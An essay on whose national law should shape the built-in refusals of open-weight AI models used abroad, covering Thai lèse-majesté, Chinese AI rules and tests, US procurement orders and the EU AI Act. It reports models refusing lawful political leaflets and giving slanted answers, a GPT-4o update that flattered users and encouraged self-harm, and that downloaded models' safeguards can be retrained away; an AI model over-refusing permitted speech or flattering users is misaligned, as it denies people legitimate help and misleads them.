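# Whose law an open-weight model's built-in restrictions should follow once it is used abroad

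## How one country's law ends up in a model used everywhere

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set by training, so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and alter it. Developers train these models under one country's law, but people use them around the world. Models sometimes refuse to write things because of a particular country's law, or appear to, and if the refusal is built into the weights, every downloaded copy includes it. This raises the question of whose law such refusals should follow once the model is used abroad. The question has become more pressing as Chinese open-weight models have spread. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, describes their growing adoption worldwide, including in the United States.

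### A leaflet about the king of Thailand

Suppose a woman in Brisbane is organising a protest and asks a chatbot for a leaflet criticising the king of Thailand, and the chatbot declines to write it. A Chinese company trained the model behind the chatbot and published the weights. A German company downloaded them and runs the model on servers in Germany.

The request comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), but the Chinese developer and the German host are additions. The Board independently reviews content decisions by Meta, the American company that owns Facebook. In March 2026 it sent requests for protest flyers to ten models from six companies, from an Australian internet address and mostly to servers in the United States. Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, refused all five requests for a flyer about Thailand's King Vajiralongkorn but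 wrote one every time the target was Donald Trump or Charles III. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, whose weights are not public, once replied that it could not produce content that "critiques the King of Thailand or violates lèse-majesté laws". Lèse-majesté is the crime of insulting a monarch.

Gemini's reply shows that the model connects the request with Thai law, but not that anyone at Google decided to apply Thai law in Australia. The Board cautions that the reasons a model gives for a refusal do not reliably explain what caused it.

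Four legal orders have some connection with the Brisbane request. One is the developer's home law, the law of the country where it is established and trains the model, which here is China. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarises Chinese law as requiring providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. None of these categories obviously covers a foreign king. But a developer who can be punished for blocking too little, and not for blocking too much, has a reason to block more than the law requires. Liu and colleagues expect such over-blocking because a broad refusal may be cheaper to build than one that follows the state's finer distinctions.

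The host is subject to German law and the European Union's rules on AI models. Germany once had a special offence of insulting foreign heads of state, section 103 of its criminal code. According to the German Federal Government's *Cabinet overturns "lèse majesté section" of Criminal Code*, prosecutors could use it only if Germany had diplomatic relations with the offended state, that state had an equivalent provision, its government asked for a prosecution and the German government allowed one. DW's *Germany revokes lese majeste law* (2017) reports that President Erdoğan of Turkey pressed charges in 2016 over a satirical poem by the comedian Jan Böhmermann, and that the German parliament voted the following year to repeal the section from 1 January 2018. The ordinary offence of insult remains, with a maximum sentence of one year in prison. A leaflet setting out objections to the king should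 therefore cause no legal trouble in Germany, though one that merely abused him conceivably might.

The user is in Australia. The Oversight Board considers a similar case, a demonstration in Brisbane about events in China or Saudi Arabia, and treats protest material for it as clearly lawful in Australia.

That leaves Thailand, the subject of the text. Article 112 of the Thai criminal code punishes insults to the king with three to 15 years in prison, according to *The unsayable*, a guide to the offence from the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH). Prosecutors still use it. *Geography of InJustice* (2026), from Thai Lawyers for Human Rights, describes a marked growth since 2020 in cases that complainants bring far from where the accused live. Many of these cases concern political opinions posted online, and they are often brought under Article 112 together with the Computer Crime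 Act. Section 7 of the code, whose provisions on jurisdiction appear in English in the International Commission of Jurists' *Criminal Code*, also lets Thailand punish "whoever" commits certain offences against the security of the kingdom abroad, including the Article 112 offence. Section 5 treats an offence as committed in Thailand if the offender could foresee that the consequence would occur there. An older post on the academic blog New Mandala, *Long arm of Thailand's Computer Crimes Act*, records the official position at the time that people who start websites abroad that disgrace the monarchy would face penalties inside Thailand.

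Of the four countries, only Thailand clearly forbids the leaflet, and it is also the only one where nobody trained the model, ran it or typed the request. Yet the model's answer fits Thai law better than the laws of the other three.

### Where a legal rule can enter

This can happen because of the way developers build language models. A language model is a network of simple computing units, joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. In pretraining, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network, and a program adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. The model gets most of its knowledge this way, but it doesn't yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, a later and much smaller stage, the developer teaches the model how to answer and what to refuse, and the result is a file of weights.

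The file does nothing until somebody loads it onto a computer and sends it requests. A company that does this for the public usually adds its own standing instructions, filters and monitoring software, which make up the serving layer. The deployer is the company or person that runs a model or builds a product on it, in this case the German host.

A legal rule can enter a model at four points along this path, and the first is the choice of training text. A developer may leave out sources that its government bans, or include a lot of what its government publishes. Liu and colleagues cite research that found state-controlled media in training collections, and found that exposure to it makes a model's answers more favourable to the leaders and institutions those media promote. This can happen without anyone intending it. If a law frightens people out of writing about a subject, a model has less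 criticism of that subject to learn from.

The effects of choosing a model's training text are stored in its weights, so every downloaded copy has them. Choosing the text is better suited to keeping knowledge out of a model than to making it refuse requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on filtering and concludes that leaving out whole domains of science or engineering can limit a model durably, while filtering aimed at simpler tendencies, such as whether it refuses harmful requests, does not. Missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation for the leaflet case, because a model that cites lèse-majesté laws was trained on text about Thailand.

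Post-training is the more direct route. The developer shows the model examples of requests with the approved answers, or has it produce answers and rewards the better ones. If the approved answer to a request for an anti-monarchy flyer is a polite refusal, the model learns to refuse, and it may also refuse requests that weren't in the examples. Post-training also changes the weights. A refusal, evasion or slant that the weights produce is a built-in restriction, and every unaltered copy of the model has it, wherever it is used.

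The word "unaltered" matters because anyone who has the weights can train the model further. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough additional training on enough data, and they count thousands of published text models whose makers tried to do this. A model made by retraining another is called a derivative model. But retraining takes some skill and a reason to do it. A German company that wanted a cheap customer-service assistant may never have asked the model about a king, and so would not know that it has a restriction to remove.

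The third way a country's law can shape a model's answers is through the system prompt, a text that the deployer places before every conversation and that the model treats as standing instructions. A single line may be enough to stop the model from discussing the Thai monarchy. The Chinese company's instructions for its own chatbot stay on its servers, and the German host writes others. A developer can publish a recommended prompt along with the weights, but nobody who downloads the weights has to keep it.

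Finally, filters are separate programs that check the request before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the user. They also aren't part of the model that people download. A developer can offer them for download alongside it, which Casper and colleagues consider valuable, but they add that anyone who has the model can trivially switch them off.

A company can comply with a law by filtering its own website, which affects the people who visit it, or by teaching a model the same rule in post-training. If the company then publishes the model, the rule affects everyone who runs it. According to Liu and colleagues, governments could always compel the companies within their reach, but the restrictions used to stay with those companies instead of travelling with the technology.

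A refusal looks much the same from the outside whichever layer produced it. The Oversight Board's test narrows the possibilities a little. The Board wrote its own system prompt, which told the models to follow the user's instructions exactly, and turned off the extra content filters that the cloud companies offer. A cloud service, not Meta, ran Llama 4 Maverick. The weights are therefore the most likely source of the five refusals. The Board does not name a definite cause, but suggests that the weaker differences between countries may come from associations in the training text, and the more consistent ones from post-training.

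### Why a download is unlike a website

Governments have dealt for about thirty years with websites that are lawful in one country and unlawful in another, and their methods depend on the site having an operator who can change it. Social media companies faced with a restrictive national law often geo-block a post, hiding it from users in that country and leaving it up elsewhere. The Oversight Board considers this a less restrictive way to comply than removing the post for everyone.

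The host of an AI model is in a similar position. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for deciding how widely developers should release models of different strengths, lists what a host can do after release: monitor use, limit its rate, spot anomalies, revoke a user's access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, and withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. The proposal uses this to argue against publishing the most capable models, but it is true of any model. It also means that the developer cannot change downloaded copies when a government wants a restriction removed or added.

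One consequence is that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it hosts, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. A platform that distributes models can take one down, which makes it harder to find, but copies already downloaded keep working.

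The developer also does not know where the copies are. A website can guess each visitor's country from their internet address, but the Chinese company in the example receives no signal when a server in Germany starts up its model, or when a person in Australia sends that server a request. The weights contain nothing that detects the country they are running in. Unless somebody specifies the country, the model can only infer it from the conversation, and a request about the Thai king may look as if it came from Thailand.

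Downloaded copies of a model also stay the same when the law changes. Suppose a German developer had published a model in 2017 that was trained to refuse to write insults to foreign heads of state, which were then an offence under section 103 of the German criminal code. The offence was abolished on 1 January 2018. A website could have dropped its corresponding rule that morning, but the downloaded copies would have kept refusing, in Germany and everywhere else, until their holders replaced or retrained them. New prohibitions raise the same problem, because a developer can publish a stricter version but cannot make anybody install it.

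### Which state may do what

Lawyers use the word "jurisdiction" for three different powers that are easily confused. The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a chapter from a handbook for judges, separates them. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's power to make its law apply to a person or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is its power to bring people before its courts. Jurisdiction to enforce is its power to compel obedience or punish disobedience.

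All three powers rest mainly on territoriality, the principle that a state governs what happens within its borders. The power to make rules extends furthest beyond those borders, and a law that claims to govern conduct or effects outside the state that made it is called extraterritorial. International law recognises several grounds for such claims, including a state's power to bind its own nationals abroad. Under the protective principle, a state may also punish foreigners abroad for a limited class of offences against its security or vital interests, such as espionage or counterfeiting its money. Thailand's code lists lèse-majesté among the offences against the security of the kingdom, which frames its claim under the protective principle, though other states may well doubt that insulting the monarchy belongs in the same class as espionage.

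The most important ground for published weights is the effects doctrine, which lets a state regulate what a foreigner does abroad if it has a substantial effect at home. The American Society of International Law traces the idea in American law to a 1911 Supreme Court opinion by Justice Holmes. He allowed a state to punish acts done elsewhere that were meant to cause harm within it and did, provided the state could get the culprit within its power. The current American restatement of the law, reproduced on the open casebook platform H2O, still requires the effect to be substantial. One leaflet handed out in Brisbane would be unlikely to have a substantial effect in Bangkok, but a model with millions of users might have one in many countries at once, which could give dozens of states an arguable right to regulate its developer.

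Making a rule is much easier than enforcing it, because a country can enforce its laws almost exclusively within its own territory. Thai police may not arrest the organiser in Brisbane without Australia's consent, but they could arrest her if she later flew to Bangkok.

Even where a state has a good claim, its courts may hold back out of comity, or respect for another state's laws and interests. The Federal Court of Australia did so in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024). In April 2024 a man stabbed a bishop during a sermon near Sydney, and a video of the attack circulated on the social network X. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, ordered X to remove 65 posts containing the video. The statute defines "removed" as inaccessible to users in Australia, but the Commissioner wanted the video hidden from users everywhere. Justice Kennett refused to extend a temporary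 order requiring X to hide it worldwide. "Most likely, the notice would be ignored or disparaged in other countries," he wrote, as quoted in The Nightly's *Aussie internet cop can't police the global web*. The law firm A&O Shearman points out in *Australia cannot censor the global internet* that the court relied on comity even though the statute expressly claims to apply abroad.

The judge would not let one country's standard decide what the whole world could watch. A developer who trains a national standard into published weights comes close to doing that, without a court order. The comparison is imperfect because users can choose a competing model. Two of the ten models in the Oversight Board's test, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, never refused a request for a protest flyer, whoever it was about. The organiser in Brisbane could use one of those, but only if she realised that the refusal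 came from the model she had chosen and not from a law that binds her.

There are four main views on whose law the built-in restrictions should follow. The first is that they should follow the developer's home law, under which the model was trained. The second is that they should follow the law of the place of use, so that a person in Brisbane gets what Australia permits and a person in Bangkok gets what Thailand permits. The third is that developers should follow an international human rights standard and leave out any national restriction that falls short of it. The fourth is that developers should build in as few restrictions as possible and leave the rest to whoever deploys the model.

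## The case for following the developer's home law

A developer who takes the first view builds in the restrictions its own country's law requires and leaves out those that only other countries want. Chinese law has no rule protecting the king of Thailand, so on this view a model trained in China ought to write the leaflet for Brisbane. If the organiser asked instead for a leaflet calling for Taiwan's independence, which Chinese law treats as separatism, the model would refuse, even though Australian law allows both leaflets.

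This view has a modest and an ambitious version. The modest version is that a developer does not wrong foreign users by leaving its home country's restrictions in the weights it publishes. The ambitious version is that home law is the right standard for everyone who uses the model, wherever they are. Most of the arguments support the modest version much better.

### Why the home state has a strong claim

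Developers build restrictions into a model during training, when only the home state has officials who can enter the company and ask questions. China's main regulation on chatbots and image generators, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires companies to explain to inspectors where their training data came from, how staff labelled it and how the algorithms work. A foreign regulator gets the finished model and can test its answers, but it can't order the developer's staff to show how they trained it to give those answers.

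The developer also cannot lawfully ignore its home state. A company in Hangzhou that rejects a demand from the Australian government may lose some Australian business, but if it defies the Chinese government, it risks an order to suspend its service and, in serious cases, criminal charges. Its engineers would have to take that risk for the benefit of strangers if they were asked to follow a foreign standard against their own country's law. This is probably the best argument for following home law, but it covers only the restrictions that home law actually requires.

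Following the developer's home law also gives developers and importers more certainty. A small company can find out what one country's law requires and check its model before release, but it could not do so for each of the nearly two hundred countries where its weights might be used. Importers can look up that same law to learn what a model is likely to refuse.

Finally, nobody has to use the model. The German host in the Brisbane example could have chosen a different one or retrained this one. The host is like a distributor offered a film that foreign censors have already cut. The distributor can buy the cut version, ask for the missing scenes or buy another film, and few people would say the censors have imposed their law on the distributor's country.

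### The European Union's country-of-origin principle

The European Union has applied home law to online services since 2000, through its directive on electronic commerce. Lawyers call this the country-of-origin principle. Each member state must ensure that the online services established on its territory comply with its own law, including when their customers are in other member states. In return, the other member states may not restrict those services on grounds that the directive covers. For example, a website run from Dublin must follow Irish law, and a French authority that objects to it normally has to take the matter up with Ireland.

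The principle has exceptions. An annex excludes whole subjects, including copyright and consumer contracts. A member state may also act against a particular service from another member state to protect public policy, public health, public security or consumers. Public policy includes protecting minors and fighting incitement to hatred. The state must first ask the home state to deal with the problem and must tell the European Commission what it plans to do, though in an emergency it may act first and explain afterwards.

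The EU's Court of Justice read this exception narrowly in *Google Ireland v KommAustria* (2023). Austria had passed a law requiring large platforms, wherever in the Union they were established, to handle complaints and publish reports. The Irish companies behind Google, Facebook and TikTok objected that only Ireland could regulate them in this way. The Court agreed, holding that a state may use the exception against a given service, but not to impose general rules on a whole category of services.

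So home-country control has worked for online content for a quarter of a century, but the states involved agreed to it. Each member state accepts the others' law because the others accept its own. The same charter of fundamental rights binds all of them when they apply EU law, which gives a French user some protection against a bad Irish rule. Companies established outside the Union cannot rely on the principle. Australia has no such agreement with China, and no common court could hear the Brisbane organiser's complaint. The exceptions also work only if somebody can still restrict the service, and nobody can do that with weights that people have already downloaded.

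### What the Interim Measures cover

China is the most important test of the home-law view, because its law forbids a lot of content and people all over the world use its companies' open-weight models. Seven government bodies issued China's Interim Measures in July 2023, and the measures took effect that August. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites subversion of the state or the overturn of the socialist system, harms the nation's image, advocates separatism or undermines national unity. The list also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity, and false and harmful information, much of which other countries also restrict.

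Under Article 2, the Measures apply to the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public" in mainland China. They do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering a service to the mainland public. A Chinese company that trained a model and offered it only to Australians would seem to fall outside them.

Article 20 covers the reverse case. If a service from abroad reaches people in the mainland and breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other agencies take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it. Under the two articles, whether Chinese content rules apply depends on the public a service reaches, not on the developer's nationality. This is much closer to the law of the place of use than to home law. To justify a model's refusal to answer a Brisbane user's question about Taiwan, supporters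 of the home-law view therefore have to extend these rules further than their drafters did.

The Measures also never mention weights, downloads or open-source release. Article 22 defines a provider as someone who uses the technology to provide services, "including providing generative AI services through programmable interfaces and other means". The duties of a provider make little sense for someone who only publishes a file. Providers must sign agreements with registered users, handle complaints, protect usage records and stop the generation of illegal content when they discover it, which a company can do only for a service it runs. Article 7 adds that providers must use foundation models from lawful sources, so the drafters knew that a provider might build on someone else's model, and they still put the duties on the provider. A regulator could perhaps still stretch "other means" in Article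 22 to cover a published file, especially as people in the mainland can download it too.

China also has a criminal law against inciting separatism, with no exception for foreign audiences, so a cautious company might worry about a model's answers even in English. Home law can therefore explain why a restriction is in the exported weights, but the text of the Interim Measures does not require it to be there.

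### How a Chinese service passes its tests

Under Article 17, a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of recent filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

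China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), sets out what a service should be able to show. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The T marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but its introduction says that it supports filing, testing and evaluation. The model developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax helped draft it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which published the English translation, doubts how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

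The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight repeat the prohibitions in Article 4, nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover matters such as trade secrets, privacy and unreliable medical information. Testers need a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight Article 4 risks and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. They should update the library every week. They also need three banks of test questions, updated every month.

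| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers acceptable? | 2,000 questions on all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Does the model refuse when it should? | 500 questions on 17 risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does the model answer when it should? | 500 questions | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

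People check one sample of answers, and software checks another using keywords and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories). The 90% threshold is in the main text of the standard, while the two refusal thresholds are in an appendix marked "for reference".

The third and most unusual test must include questions on China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", along with subjects such as gender and health. A model that refused everything touching on Chinese politics would fail. This partly checks the over-blocking that Liu and colleagues expect, but it doesn't make the answers any freer. A model that must answer a question about the political system without harming the national image will do best with a favourable answer. The tests therefore reward slanted answers to some questions and refusal to answer others.

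### Why the restrictions end up in the weights

A company could try to meet the standard by putting filters around an unrestricted model. If the model writes an argument for Tibetan independence, a filter can delete it before the user sees it, which achieves the law's purpose. But the standard applies its 90% threshold to "model-generated content", which its section on training defines as the model's direct output before any other processing. If that definition also applies in the section on output, as the shared wording suggests, the deleted argument counts as a failure.

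Three of the 31 risks are plainly political: subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each, or 150 in a bank of 2,000. A model could fail all 150 and still score 92.5%, so this test is less strict than it looks. In the refusal test, however, at least 60 of the 500 questions must cover the same three risks, so a model that answered them all could refuse no more than 88%, below the required 95%. The standard does not state whether a refusal by a filter counts in that test. A system prompt might also help a company pass, since it changes what the model itself generates.

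Other provisions deal more directly with training, which changes the model's weights. The standard requires companies to treat content safety as one of the main measures of quality during training. It suggests using the test questions to improve the model and training it further on examples that staff have labelled for safety. Assessors then look for these steps in the training records. Article 14 of the Interim Measures applies after launch and lists further training as one way to correct illegal output.

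The tests' question banks must also cover every language that the service supports, and the standard lists English as an example. A company that offers its Chinese customers an English-speaking assistant must make it comply in English too. This would help explain why a user in Brisbane encounters the same restrictions without using Chinese.

None of this obliges the company to publish the same weights it uses at home, but it has good reasons to. A second version would need its own post-training and testing, and would mostly benefit foreigners who pay nothing for the download. Companies in China also download open-weight models. If they offer a public service, they become providers and have to file the service themselves, so they will prefer weights that are likely to pass.

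Following home law may also make a government more willing to allow open releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, considers why Beijing had not stopped open releases by August, although it could. One of his hypotheses is that officials feel secure about dissent at home because they closely monitor the domestic internet, and because models have "some degree of political discipline" in their weights when companies publish them. If he is right, a developer who published an unrestricted version would remove one of the things that make officials comfortable with open release.

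A company can still make separate decisions about its hosted service and its downloadable weights. DeepSeek published a risk policy on 3 December 2026 that requires separate approval for each, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The policy covers dangerous capabilities, not political content, but a company that already reviews its downloads separately could also train them differently if it wanted to.

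### China's export rule of October 2026

Chinese law began to cover open release in October 2026. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the ministries' Announcement No. 48, contains the draft, which would add 23 AI technologies to the list. Public consultation closed on 15 November, but a registration requirement took effect at once. Until the revised list comes into force, companies must register before they export any of the technologies in the draft. The requirement covers licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, which is what an open-weight licence does.

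China's draft revision of its technology export catalogue would restrict the export of models with more than two trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). But it would exempt models that companies have already published, and new open releases would get automatic licences. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the commerce ministry distinguishes between two ways of selling a restricted model abroad. Installing it on foreign servers counts as exporting technology, while letting foreigners use it through an app or website does not.

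None of the published reasons for the controls concerns what a model will write about politics. The ministry emphasises malicious software and attacks on critical infrastructure. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an article from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, adds technology for large computing clusters and models trained on sensitive national data. It also reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and completed open releases. Exporters must state on the registration form who is exporting what, to whom, for what use and at what price. China therefore now has a checkpoint for new open releases, which officials could one day use to demand political restrictions in exported weights, although the October announcement contains no such demand.

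### The American government as a customer

American law restricts developers much less. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, makes it very hard for the government to dictate how a private company's model discusses politics. The government has more freedom when buying a model for its own use. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to be ideologically neutral. Under the neutrality requirement, developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives "diversity, equity and inclusion" as its main example of an ideology to keep out.

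The order doesn't regulate what companies sell to anyone else, and it lets them satisfy the neutrality condition by disclosing material such as their system prompts and test results. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, issued guidance for carrying out the order (memorandum M-26-04). Agencies had to put the two conditions into their contracts for language models, and had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Companies must supply at least basic documentation of the model and a way for users to report answers that break the conditions.

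An American developer that wants federal contracts can meet these terms with a separate version or a special system prompt. But it has the same reason as a Chinese developer to train one model for everybody. If it does, and then publishes the weights, people in Brisbane get answers adjusted to suit an American administration's preferences. The developer can't defend this by saying it must obey its own law, because no law required the adjustment for anyone except a federal customer. The pressure is also weaker than in China, where a company must satisfy its regulator before it can offer a chatbot to the public. An American company that ignores the order loses only its sales to the government. A later president can also withdraw an executive order with a signature, but that would not change the copies people have already downloaded.

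### Users who had no say in the law

The main objection to the home-law view is that it subjects people to rules they did not make and cannot change. The organiser in Brisbane can vote against an Australian speech law, campaign against it or challenge it in court. She can do none of this about Article 4 of the Interim Measures. Many people in China have little influence over it either, but they at least live in the country it was written for.

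Defenders can reply that Article 4 doesn't bind her. She commits no offence by writing the leaflet herself or using another model. They can argue that people need a say in laws that can punish them, but not in every foreign law that has shaped a product they are free not to use. She also has no vote on the private policies of American AI companies, which help decide what their models refuse.

This reply is fair to the extent that she is free to refuse the model, which depends on knowing what she is using. Chinese users are better informed because the Cyberspace Administration of China requires apps to display the name and filing number of the model behind them, and the standard requires services to disclose their limitations. These duties apply to services in China, not to foreign hosts running the same weights, so a customer of the German host may see only the host's brand. She would at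 least be suspicious if the model refused to answer a question about Taiwan, but not if it gave a fluent, slightly slanted answer, which the Chinese tests encourage wherever they penalise refusal.

Disclosure would fix much of this. A developer could publish, along with the weights, a list of the subjects on which it trained the model to satisfy its home law. This would take little work, since the company already has the test questions. Importers could then decide whether the restrictions matter for their purposes, and the modest version of the view would be fairly easy to defend. But the developers with the most to disclose may be the least free to do so, because a public list of forbidden political subjects could itself offend the regulator.

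The ambitious version, which holds that home law is the right standard for everyone, has a problem that disclosure doesn't solve. If the Chinese company moved its headquarters and all its staff to Singapore and trained the same model there, then under that standard the proper answer to a Brisbane user's question about Taiwan would change on the day of the move, although nothing about her, her country or her question had changed. The company's location is a good reason for the company to obey a law, but it is hard to see why it should determine what she can read.

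## The case for following the law of each country where the model is used

On the second view, a model should write the leaflet about the king of Thailand for the organiser in Brisbane but not for somebody in Bangkok. That would not change for either user if the Chinese developer moved to Singapore.

### Why the user's country has a claim

The main objection to the home-law view is that users abroad have no say in the law, which is also an argument for following the law of the country where the model is used. People can usually influence the laws of the country they live in, and legislators there have to defend a restriction to the people it affects.

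The user's country also deals with most of the consequences. A false rumour about a town can start a riot there but have no effect elsewhere, and the local authorities know the language and history that make it dangerous. European courts already take a similar approach to most civil wrongs. Under the EU's Rome II regulation, they normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, wherever the wrongdoer acted. The regulation excludes defamation and privacy because governments could not agree on them, so choosing which law to apply seems harder for speech than for a car crash.

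Finally, exporters of ordinary goods already follow the importing country's rules. A Japanese carmaker that sells in Australia builds those cars to Australian safety standards, and few people would say that Australia is imposing its law on Japan. But the carmaker can put the steering wheel on the right for Australia and on the left for Germany, whereas a developer who publishes one set of weights supplies the same product to both. Most of the difficulties with following each country's law come from that difference.

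Defenders also have to decide what counts as the place of use. In the Brisbane example, the model runs in Germany, the user is in Australia, and somebody in Thailand might read the leaflet if she posts a photograph of it. Australia has the best claim under all three arguments, since she lives there and plans to hand out the leaflet there. Germany can regulate the host as a business. But if "use" included every place where somebody reads the result, Thai law would apply after all, so the view only works if the place of use is where the user is.

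### China's stated policy

China's government has endorsed a similar view. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) calls on countries to respect each other's sovereignty and to "strictly abide by" each other's laws when they supply AI products or services abroad. China has also put the text on record at the United Nations.

The initiative is a set of suggestions to other governments, so a foreign user can't enforce it. It also doesn't state whether a free download counts as a product or service, although a later paragraph encourages countries to make AI available under open-source terms.

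Even if it does count, the promise requires less than it seems to, because laws on speech mostly forbid things and rarely oblige anyone to write something on request. A Chinese model's refusal to discuss Taiwan with a user in Brisbane breaks no obvious Australian law, so its developer can follow Australian law and leave every Chinese restriction in the weights. The initiative would require the developer to add restrictions that Australian law requires, but not to remove those that only Chinese law requires. The second view helps the organiser only if it requires the model to refuse what the law forbids where it is used, and to refuse nothing merely because another country forbids it.

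The same paragraph of the initiative opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or to intervene in other countries' internal affairs. A government that found a deliberate slant in a Chinese model's answers about its own elections could quote this passage to Beijing. The passage would be less useful for objecting to a model's refusal to answer questions about Taiwan, because Beijing considers Taiwan an internal affair of China.

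### When a download reaches the EU market

The European Union's AI Act is a detailed example of a law that applies based on where an AI system is marketed rather than where its developer is based. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it in July 2026, mainly to give companies more time to comply. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most of the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028. The amendments did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

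Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text of the EU's AI Act. Article 2 applies the Act to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established. A general-purpose model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks, which includes almost every well-known chatbot model. Placing it on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of commercial activity, whether or not people pay for it. Under the Act, a company that develops a model and places it on the market under its own name is a "provider".

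The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply these definitions to published weights. Uploading a model to a public repository for direct download on the EU market counts as placing it on that market, and the provider is the developer, not the company that runs the repository. A developer in Hangzhou that uploads its weights to Hugging Face, an American repository used worldwide, therefore takes on duties under EU law even if it has no office or contracts in Europe.

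EU law can also apply to a developer that never dealt with Europe. Suppose the Hangzhou company supplies its model only to an Australian firm, which builds it into an app and sells the app in France. The Commission then treats the model as being on the Union market and the Hangzhou company as its provider. If the Hangzhou company has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the Union, the Australian firm becomes the provider instead.

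The guidelines set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

### What the Act asks of a developer

The duties depend on the licence and on how powerful the model is. A model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

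| Duty | Free and open-source model | Other model | Model with systemic risk, under any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
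| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack | No | No | Yes |

An open-weight model qualifies for the exemption in the first column only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, alter and pass on the model for free. The Commission lists terms that disqualify a licence, including restrictions to research use and limits on the number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 4 doesn't qualify, even though anyone can find the weights online, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

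The exemption helps the largest developers least. Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 when The Next Web covered the model in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. The article points out that a frontier model is likely to exceed the systemic-risk threshold. Its developer would then have every duty in the last column, however generous the licence.

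To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish information on how to use the model, which could help foreign users find out about built-in restrictions. The Commission expects this information to cover at least the model's capabilities and limitations, and a trained refusal to discuss Taiwan is arguably a limitation. The guidelines do not mention political restrictions, but an importer could reasonably ask for them to be included.

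The Act requires records, tests and ways of managing risk. None of the duties in the table concerns what a model may write about a king, a government or a war, and the Act leaves most speech offences to the criminal codes of the member states. A German host deciding whether a leaflet is an unlawful insult has to look in German law.

The July 2026 amendments added an exception by banning the use of AI systems to generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. An AI system is a finished product, such as an app, not the model inside it. According to White & Case, the ban covers images, video and audio, so it doesn't affect a model that only writes text. Open-source systems are exempt from much of the Act, but not from this ban.

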